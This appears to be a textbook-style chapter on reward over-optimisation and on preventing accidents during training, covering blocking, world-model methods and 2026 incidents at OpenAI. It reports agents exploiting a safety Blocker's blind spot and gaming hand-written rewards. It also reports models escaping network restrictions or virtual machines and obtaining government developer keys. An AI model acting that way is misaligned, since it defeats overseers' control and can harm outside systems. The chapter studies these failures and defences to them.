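Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one, as in the lower rows of the delivery table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Repeatedly asking people would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold score.

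The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted two formulas:

Best of n answers: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

In the first method, the language model stays the same and writes n answers, and the reward model picks one. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

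Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern recurs across training methods and model sizes.

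Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also indicates that K should grow in step with the logarithm of M, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

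Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models based on Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M. The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or the square root of M, but for the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. The researchers only selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the rule on a policy in training.

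### Staying close to known behaviour

Given these curves, one could stop training before the peak or rely on the penalty for drift, but the penalty does not make the reward more accurate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty reached the same gold score at a given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

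In robot tasks, Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and reduced the reward by a penalty based on the network's output. The policies got worse, apparently because they could now exploit errors in that network too.

A limit on average drift also lets rare disasters become more common. In the delivery example, the penalty of β = 4 gives the highest true reward in the table, but crashes rise from 2 to 7 per cent of runs.

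### Fresh labels

If a person judges the current policy's behaviour, the reward model can learn that the behaviour it overrated is bad. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model as the labeller. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the labeller compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model had negative gold scores, but after four rounds the scores stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

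The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. This may help explain why Tien and colleagues' robot still performed badly even though their reward model predicted preferences well. They added comparisons with ten new runs in each of 50 rounds but kept training the same policy.

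Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained more capable models, using Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and a copy of the weaker model graded the answers during training. With an unchanged grader, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best point, this training gave Qwen only 8 per cent, and Haiku 39 per cent, of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores.

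When the grader regularly learned from the expert's written assessments of new answers, both models achieved the full improvement. Haiku needed a tenth as many expert assessments as direct training, and Qwen needed a third. A Qwen grader that learned from the expert's numerical scores without the written reasons led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. In a related test, the expert's feedback went into the grader's instructions, and choosing the answers on which the grader and expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

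Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and used a program as the expert, so the exact savings are uncertain. Still, their results and those of Wolf and colleagues are the best evidence for any of the remedies, because fresh labels correct the reward itself. The labels correct it only after the policy has produced the overrated behaviour, so the delivery robot has to hit the desk before anyone can give the collision a low rating.

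## Why ratings do not prevent accidents during training

If a robot breaks a parcel in a collision, a low rating makes the next collision less likely but does not undo the damage. A broken parcel may be acceptable while the robot learns, but knocking a visitor down the stairs would not be. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. By this definition, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic for a car that is learning to drive, even though weeks of driving too slowly could be tolerated.

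### The argument in four steps

Ratings on their own cannot meet that standard, for four reasons.

1. A judgement comes after the act. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 3 to 11 metres in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that a live trainer takes to respond. People who judge recorded clips respond minutes or hours later.
2. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so it tries harmful actions about as readily as useful ones.
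3. Nobody sees most of what the agent does. In the 2017 Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people saw less than 1 per cent of it.
4. An agent that learns by trial and error, without prior knowledge, avoids a harmful action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and got a bad result.

Suppose the delivery robot can turn onto the open staircase at position 3 and at first picks every move at random. Starting from position 1, it falls in about 18 per cent of its runs. If a program shows people one run in a hundred, chosen at random, the robot will fall a hundred times on average before anyone rates a fall. Someone would probably notice a wrecked robot sooner, but dents in the wall could go unnoticed for a long time. Watching every run would reduce the number of falls, but no form of passive feedback could reliably prevent the first fall.

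### Where the argument holds

This problem arises only when an action has real effects before anyone judges it. In a simulator, the agent still has to try a harmful action to learn about it, but the action has no real effects and the program restarts afterwards. As Saunders and colleagues note, researchers do not care if an Atari agent dies millions of times while it learns a game.

Plain text generation is safe because only a labeller reads the early answers, and those answers are already far from random. Text that goes straight to the public lacks the protection of a labeller reading it first. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

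Cars and robots affect the world as soon as they move, and software agents do so as soon as they run code, send messages or change files on their own.

| Setting | Does the act have real effects before anyone judges it? | Does the agent start without knowledge of the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a simulator | No | Usually |
| Language model writing for labellers | No | No |
| Car or robot trained from scratch | Yes | Yes |
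| Language model with access to live systems | Yes | Only in part |

A language model is trained on text describing many dangers, so a software agent built on one does not have to experience each danger to avoid it. For such an agent, the argument therefore shows only that a rating given after an accident cannot prevent it, not that an accident must happen.

### Stopping the action before it takes effect

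If a person's judgement comes too late to prevent an accident, one solution is to apply it before the action is carried out. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program placed between the agent and its environment. The program passes on most of the agent's actions but blocks any that a person considers dangerous, a method called action pruning.

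In one example, an agent moves through a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a program stops the action from reaching the environment. The program instead returns the agent's current cell as its new position, with a reward of −200 or less. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened, but it becomes less likely to try the move again, without ever having entered the lava.

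The person has to know which actions to hold back, though she can be fairly vague about their values. Suppose her estimate of every action value, written Q_H, is off by at most β. The program then allows action a in state s only if

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

where the maximum covers all the actions in that state. The best action always passes this test, because its own estimate is at most β too low and any rival's is at most β too high. An action that passes can be at most 4β worse than the best one.

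With a discount factor of 0.9, a step right from position 3 is worth 9 to the delivery robot. If falling down the stairs is worth −200, the two actions differ by 209, so the rule is certain to block the fall if β is below about 52. Rough knowledge is therefore enough to rule out terrible actions, but the supervisor must have some idea that the stairs are there and that they are bad, which the robot does not know. The proof also covers each action separately, assuming the agent behaves perfectly afterwards, so the losses from several mediocre actions can add up to more than 4β.

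Abel and colleagues wrote programs to stand in for the human, because a real person would have had a huge amount of work and might have slowed training too much. Saunders and colleagues tried the approach with real people.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

The method of Saunders and colleagues has three phases.

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its normal reward.
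2. The game stops while a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions from the recorded frames.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker remains in place for as long as the agent acts.

The Blocker scores each proposed action by how dangerous it looks and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent can learn the game.

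Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers treated one outcome in each of three games as catastrophic. Two of them watched the agents play.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With a person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
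| Road Runner (a chase game) | The character dies on the first level | More than 10,000, at 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and the protected agents went on to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked without a miss on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden part of the screen.

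The Road Runner result is a fifty-fold improvement but falls well short of the researchers' standard. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent would still die about a thousand times in ten million frames.

All three catastrophes were also well suited to blocking, because a player can avert them at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle only has to move up before it enters the forbidden zone. A lost point, by contrast, may result from a decisive error made hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would have to play Pong well to prevent lost points, whereas these overseers needed no skill at the games. Saunders and colleagues point out that driving involves both kinds of accident, and they expect blocking to help more with those that a late correction can avert.

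### Why the penalised agent never stopped

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no human to block their actions after an initial period. Of their experiments, this is the closest to learning from ratings, and the conditions were better than most raters could offer. The agents were protected at the start and received penalties during play instead of hours later. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was also larger than the best score the agents ever achieved, so no catastrophe could earn an agent enough points to make up for the penalty.

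These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. The Space Invaders result is the weakest of the three because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which made a large penalty impossible.

To find out why the accidents continued, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent protected by the Blocker attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

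| Still learning? | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the most likely action | 0.079 |
| No | Random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.003 |
| No | Always the most likely action | 0 |

When the researchers removed the agent's random choices but let it keep learning, the accident rate rose, which suggests that those choices were not the main cause. The rate fell only when they switched learning off, which suggests catastrophic forgetting.

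A single network controls the agent's behaviour in every situation, so an update that improves one part of its play can change another. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience no longer includes any penalties, so its policy drifts until it tries the forbidden move again, gets a penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

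A penalty therefore worked only while the agent kept having accidents, or at least attempting them. The detailed test covers one game and one learning algorithm. An algorithm that kept training on old accidents might forget less, but it would still need an accident to train on.

### How the first Blocker failed

Since the agent never stops trying, the Blocker has to be right every time. In Road Runner, the agent had a reason to get past the Blocker, because dying could earn it more points. The character scores on the first level by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. If it dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of that level, where it can earn more than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Earlier research had found that agents learn to kill themselves for this reason.

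The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for a long time there were few deaths. After 16 million frames the death rate rose sharply, almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the character running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger because this position looked too different from its training examples.

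The agent found the Blocker's error without needing to know that a Blocker existed. It tried many ways of dying, and the Blocker stopped most of them. The one the Blocker missed earned points, so it became more common. Agents exploit errors in a learned reward in the same way, but here the error was in the safety device. A Blocker can therefore do well on recorded examples and still fail once an agent has trained against it for long enough.

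The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had learned from. The new Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Such a large improvement from a small repair is encouraging, but they could make the repair only because the deaths were harmless and they had millions of frames of them to examine.

### What it costs to watch

A Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, or of attempts at them, and the person has to sit through everything that happens in between. Saunders and colleagues express the total time C as

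C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 contained an attempted catastrophe, and 120 attempts were enough. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

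The total was so low because the untrained agent kept trying to move the paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, even for this simple rule. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

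So the safer the agent already is, the more work it takes to build a Blocker for it. The overseers can't avoid this work by accepting a slightly worse Blocker, because if it missed one catastrophic action in a thousand and a new agent attempted one every 166 frames, the first accident would come after about 166,000 frames on average, before the Pong agent had learned to be careful.

Human oversight takes even longer when an agent reaches some dangers only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch all these frames. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous work.

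They suggest several ways to reduce the human time needed. One is to train an agent to look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them, which lowers ρ. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar area, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss such an area. Some tasks will still be impossible to supervise this way, because the person also has to react fast enough. A computer game can be slowed down to give the person time, although this also slows learning, but traffic on a motorway cannot.

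### Simulation, demonstrations and bigger penalties

Developers have other ways to avoid accidents without having a person watch for months. They can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator before moving it to the real world. Saunders and colleagues accept that this could work in principle, but object that it needs an accurate simulator and that many tasks involve people, who are hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the machine. These are also the tasks where safety matters most. Language models now imitate people far better than anything could in 2017, so this objection is weaker than it was. But a driving simulator still has to predict how real pedestrians will react to a car that drives unlike any they have seen.

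Somebody also has to decide when the agent is ready to leave the simulator. In the version that Abel and colleagues describe, a person decides this by watching the simulated agent. If the agent does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a person who watches a hundred runs has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

Starting from demonstrations removes most of the early random behaviour. Saunders and colleagues agree that an agent trained to imitate a careful human is much safer than an untrained one, especially if the human knows a simple way of doing the task that stays well clear of danger. But the agent never copies the human exactly, and any difference can lead to an unsafe action. Further training by trial and error can then bring back dangerous behaviour that the human never showed.

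Larger penalties are the weakest of the three proposals. A penalty of any size has no effect on an agent that has not yet tried the penalized action or anything like it, and the Pong test showed that the effect can fade afterwards. Penalties can also make an agent too passive, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge.

A more promising approach is to give the agent the knowledge it lacks. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists avoid certain substances that nobody has ever been exposed to, because chemists can predict what exposure would do. An agent that has learned a good world model from safe experience might likewise avoid dangerous actions without ever trying them.

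### Language-model agents in training

Developers now train language models to search the web, write code and operate other programs. On 20 September 2026, one such model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the model was supposed to find information about a particular person in a stored copy of the web. The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the model tried to reach other search engines. It failed at first, but later found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact a public chatbot.

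The direct harm seems to have been slight. Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, reports that the model sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, one of which asked for the capital of France. The failure of the safeguards was more serious, because OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, that the model could not reach the live internet.

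OpenAI said that the existing reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour, IANS reports, but the model did it anyway. A model can therefore still do something that is correctly penalised, though one incident cannot show how well penalties work in general. Neither IANS nor Doan mentions human ratings, so it is unclear whether people's judgements played any part in that signal. A program can often grade a search for a definite fact without human judgement.

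Human reaction time also mattered, on a much longer scale than in the driving example. A monitoring system raised an alert, and Doan reports that a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

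### Incidents outside training

Most of the better-known incidents of 2026 happened in testing, so they are not evidence about what an agent does while it learns from feedback. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

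Some other incidents may also have been accidents in training, but there is no sound basis for counting them. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents that found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and others that copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. The agencies reported no loss of private information. Doan writes that the models accessed government sites "during training and evaluation", without saying which incidents happened in which phase.

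### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already tightened its training before the September incident. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It listed three safeguards: monitoring to catch bad behaviour, alignment training to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. Better reward models, which OpenAI wanted to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, were only one part of the alignment training.

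Even when OpenAI's monitoring works as intended, a response can take an hour, which is quick for an investigation but long enough for a software agent to do a lot. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were supposed to pause the activity if they could not. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

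Training resumed on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company also built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This control would have considerably shortened the two-hour delay in September, although a person or an automated system still has to give the command.

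The largest change was cutting the models off from the live internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out a different approach for each stage of a model's life, and its approach for the research stage is to keep models in isolated environments. The models can still practise with browsers and other tools, but they do so in what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world" of stored web pages.

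This protects outsiders only if the isolation holds. After the July break-in, OpenAI kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and assigned AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found a limited route to the internet through almost all of them. Engadget adds that other test agents broke out of the virtual machines meant to separate them from the computers they ran on. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. The company found them by deliberately testing its isolation, whereas the Blocker's flaw in Road Runner came to light only after the agent had been exploiting it.

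## Training on simulated or recorded behaviour

OpenAI's stored web pages let a model practise without using the live internet. A robot could also practise in a simulator, but for many tasks nobody has built one. A world model, which is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will follow each action, can take the simulator's place. The agent can make its mistakes inside the world model, and the person can remain a rater, judging simulated accidents.

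### ReQueST: judging imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. Its safest form has five steps.

1. People move around the environment, keeping away from danger, while a program records them.
2. A network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent will see after each action. This is the world model.
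3. A program uses the world model to produce imagined runs, and a person judges them.
4. A reward model learns from the judgements. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
5. The agent starts to act for real. It imagines many sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model, carries out the first part of the best one and then plans again.

At the third step, the program searches for imagined runs whose reward is uncertain and runs unlike any so far. It also searches for runs with the lowest predicted reward, to show the person unsafe states, and runs with the highest, to expose reward hacking. If the delivery robot's reward model wrongly gave a crash into the desk a score of 13, the search would turn up an imagined crash, and the person could give it a low rating before the robot had broken any parcels.

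When the agents moved to new starting conditions, they performed at least twice as well as agents trained with earlier methods. But the tests used only a simple navigation task and a two-dimensional racing game, and a program rather than a person gave the labels. The world model also learned from random actions, which can themselves be unsafe.

### Apples at the edge of a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people on a harder task. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena from its own viewpoint and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

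Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring and recorded about 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds. They were told to visit as many places as possible without falling, whether or not they ate any apples. The world model learned from this footage to predict the next images pixel by pixel.

The judgements took only ten hours. Contractors drew a reward sketch for each clip, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing between clips. The curve stayed at 0 when no apple was in view, rose towards 1 as the agent approached an apple, and dropped straight to −1 when the agent got too close to the edge. A clip lasted less than a second, but its sketch gave the reward model a score for every frame.

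The first 500 sketches covered imagined runs with random actions. The reward model trained on these then guided a search for 200 more runs, half with a very high predicted reward and half with a very low one. Rahtz and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in agents after about 250 sketches, so exploration took far more effort than sketching.

The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that acted at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true reward, learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case.

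Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training, and contractors caused all of them while exploring. These figures imply at least 45 falls by contractors in each arena. On a real cliff, such falls would damage a robot as much as falls under its own control. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent them, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

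Planning was also slow. For every 50 steps, the program simulated 128 possible futures of 100 steps each, and planning 15 seconds of behaviour took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. That would be too slow to control a moving car, although faster computers and better planners would help.

### A bonus written by hand

With these sketches, the agent could earn the most reward by standing next to an apple forever, because an apple disappears once eaten. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 to be given whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had just eaten an apple.

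The agent sometimes found another way to trigger the bonus. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, then looked back and repeated this. So an experiment in learning rewards from people still needed a hand-written rule, and the agent exploited it. However, the experiment used the sketches for the harder part, judging the distance to an apple from an image, which would be difficult to program as a rule.

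The agent did worse when contractors only labelled moments as "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", eating barely one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from.

### Blocks that carry the reward

In a second version of the arena, the danger was to the training process itself. The distance between two red blocks indicated the reward, and a greater distance meant a higher reward. An agent could push one block away from the other to give itself a high reward until the end of the run.

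The standard agent moved the blocks as far apart as possible. After that, eating an apple no longer changed its reward, so it hardly learned the task. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the learned model instead of the blocks, and contractors had marked any approach to a block with −1. It was the only agent that could do the task. It still bumped into blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

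### DROPJ: playing inside the world model

ReQueST's search for informative runs takes a lot of computing time. In a later comparison on a racing game, the search needed more than three minutes to produce one clip of 50 steps, so a person who labelled 75 clips would have spent four hours waiting. DROPJ, introduced in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), replaces the search with a person who plays the game inside the world model.

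The player drives for ten rounds of about 30 seconds each, sometimes driving properly and sometimes deliberately going onto the grass. A program then cuts these imagined drives into short clips and pairs them at random. For each pair, a labeller says whether each clip is safe. The program asks which clip is better only if both are safe. Finally, the car drives by planning with both models, as in ReQueST.

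Five minutes of play produced more varied clips than four hours of searching. To test the effect on driving, the researchers used the same simple labels for both methods. The agent trained on the clips from play scored higher, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). It was also no better at staying off the grass, so the time saved is the clearer benefit.

### What a safety reason changes

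DROPJ trains its reward model with the usual loss for comparisons but changes the label to reflect the reason for the choice. The preferred clip gets a label of 1 if it was chosen because the other clip is unsafe, and 0.75 if it was chosen for any other reason, such as covering more distance.

The loss pushes the difference between the two predicted sums, first minus second, in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability that the first clip wins. If the model predicts 50 per cent, this value is 0.5 when the label is 1 and −0.5 when the label is 0.

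| First clip | Second clip | Label | Push | Gap in predicted reward at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | On the grass | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| Safe and faster | Safe and slower | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Safe | Safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| On the grass | On the grass | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A safety answer therefore starts with twice the effect on training of an answer about speed, and that effect never stops. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model will put safety first. It shows that safety answers count for more in training, but it gives no upper limit on how often the trained car will leave the road. The last row also shows a weakness in the method, which is that two unsafe clips always count as equal, so the labeller cannot say that brushing the grass is better than driving deep into it.

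One labeller spent about 66 minutes giving the 500 answers behind the main results, and the researchers tested each trained car on ten drives. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for bends, so it also scored lower than the best car trained without safety reasons.

A second labeller then judged the same pairs. The car trained on those answers never drove on the grass, and its average score was 2,086. A standard agent with access to the true reward reached about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. When both labellers gave an answer and at least one clip was unsafe, they disagreed only 2 per cent of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but two labellers are too few to show how ordinary users would do.

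A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The labeller named the worst thing that happened in either clip, and each hazard had its own weight. With potholes alone, giving safety reasons more weight than speed again made driving safer. With potholes and cars together, it reduced collisions, but the car hit more potholes and drove on the grass more. Lowering the weight of one hazard could also make another more frequent, because a car trained with less weight on collisions was sometimes knocked into a pothole. The weights are a rough way to set priorities, and someone has to tune them for each task.

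### Learning from recordings alone

With enough recordings, the agent may not need a world model. PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, trains a policy directly on recorded clips. People compare pairs of clips by how well the agent does the task, and separately label each clip safe or unsafe.

The comparisons work as in contrastive preference learning, with each clip's score measured against a reference policy. PreSa uses a similar score, ψ, for safety. It compares ψ with the average score z over all clips and calculates the probability that the policy sorts the clip correctly:

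P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y(ψ − z)))

Here y is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. A safe clip that scores 3 above the average gives a probability of 0.95, and so does an unsafe clip that scores 3 below it. Training fits the comparisons and tries to keep the average probability above a chosen level, such as 0.95. If the average probability falls below that level, the program gives the safety labels more weight.

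In tests on 38 simulated tasks, with a program giving the labels, PreSa kept its average safety cost within the limit on 31. A method that first learned separate models of reward and cost stayed within the limit on about a dozen, though it generally earned more reward. "Safe" has a weak meaning here, because some of the limits allow a cost of 40 or even 80 per run, whereas the definition used by Saunders and colleagues allows no catastrophes.

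People labelled the clips for two driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. They then judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives to be safe, compared with 63 per cent for the method with separate models. The figure was 77 per cent for a policy trained on a single overall preference meant to cover both performance and safety. Asking about safety separately seems to help, but people still judged 15 per cent of PreSa's drives to be unsafe.

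Another problem with training on recordings is that, without a simulator, the only way to estimate how safe the agent is is to run it in the real world, as Rahtz and colleagues point out.

### Learning a safety cost from live runs

Training with safety labels can still be unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) assume that a reward such as a car's travel time is easy to write down, but that nobody can list every unsafe thing a driver might do. Their method, RLSF, learns a safety cost from labels and limits how much of it the agent may incur. The agent explores freely, and an evaluator judges its runs only afterwards.

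The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, so the learner has to work out which step was to blame. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. In a run of 1,000 steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be safe, this product is only 0.00004, and such tiny numbers make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment. The estimated probability that a step is safe is then

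P(safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

and a step counts as unsafe if this is below one half.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 runs, each passing position 2 once, and falls down the stairs in 60 of them. Position 2 is harmless, but its estimated probability of being safe is only 0.4, so the program marks it as unsafe. If 90 of the next 100 runs end safely, the estimate rises to 0.65 and the program removes the mark. But a robot that has learned to avoid position 2 would not make those runs. Although the method can overestimate danger in this way, it never underestimates it given correct labels and enough data, because an unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments.

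To save the evaluator's time, the program shows only runs that contain enough states the evaluator has never seen. This worked better than choosing runs at random or by uncertainty, with about 2,000 questions in each case. On seven of eleven simulated tasks, the agents came within roughly 80 per cent of the best agent that knew the true cost. All the labels came from a program rather than a person, and on several tasks it labelled every single step, which would exhaust a person. Labelling every step was necessary in the driving tasks because untrained cars drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

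### Asking before acting

In Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, the agent also acts live, but it asks a human "parent" for permission in unfamiliar places. It proposes two actions, and the parent picks one, accepts either, or rejects both and asks for new proposals. If the agent has already asked f times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability

pᶠ

With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it keeps asking almost every time.

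The answers train the policy directly by making the chosen action more likely than the rejected one. If the delivery robot proposes turning onto the stairs or going right, and the parent chooses going right, the robot can learn that the stairs are bad without trying them. The agent also records clips in familiar places for the parent to compare later.

Frye and Feige tested this in a small grid world where the agent could fall into water and die. They trained 1,000 agents with each method.

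| Method | Average deaths before learning the best policy | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Comparisons only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Parenting with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | None |

The second and fourth rows are especially easy to compare because the parent gave about 50 answers in both. There were almost no deaths when it answered before the action, and 47 when it answered afterwards. However, the parent was a program that never made mistakes, and the grid was so small that the agent could easily tell when its surroundings were new.

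An agent that only does what its parent approves of might never outperform the parent. Frye and Feige address this by gradually lengthening the clips, because a parent can see that a move led to a good result even if they would not have thought of it. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per run. After training on clips of up to four steps, the agent came close to matching a standard agent, which watered more than five.

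Of the methods in this section, these last two still explore live.

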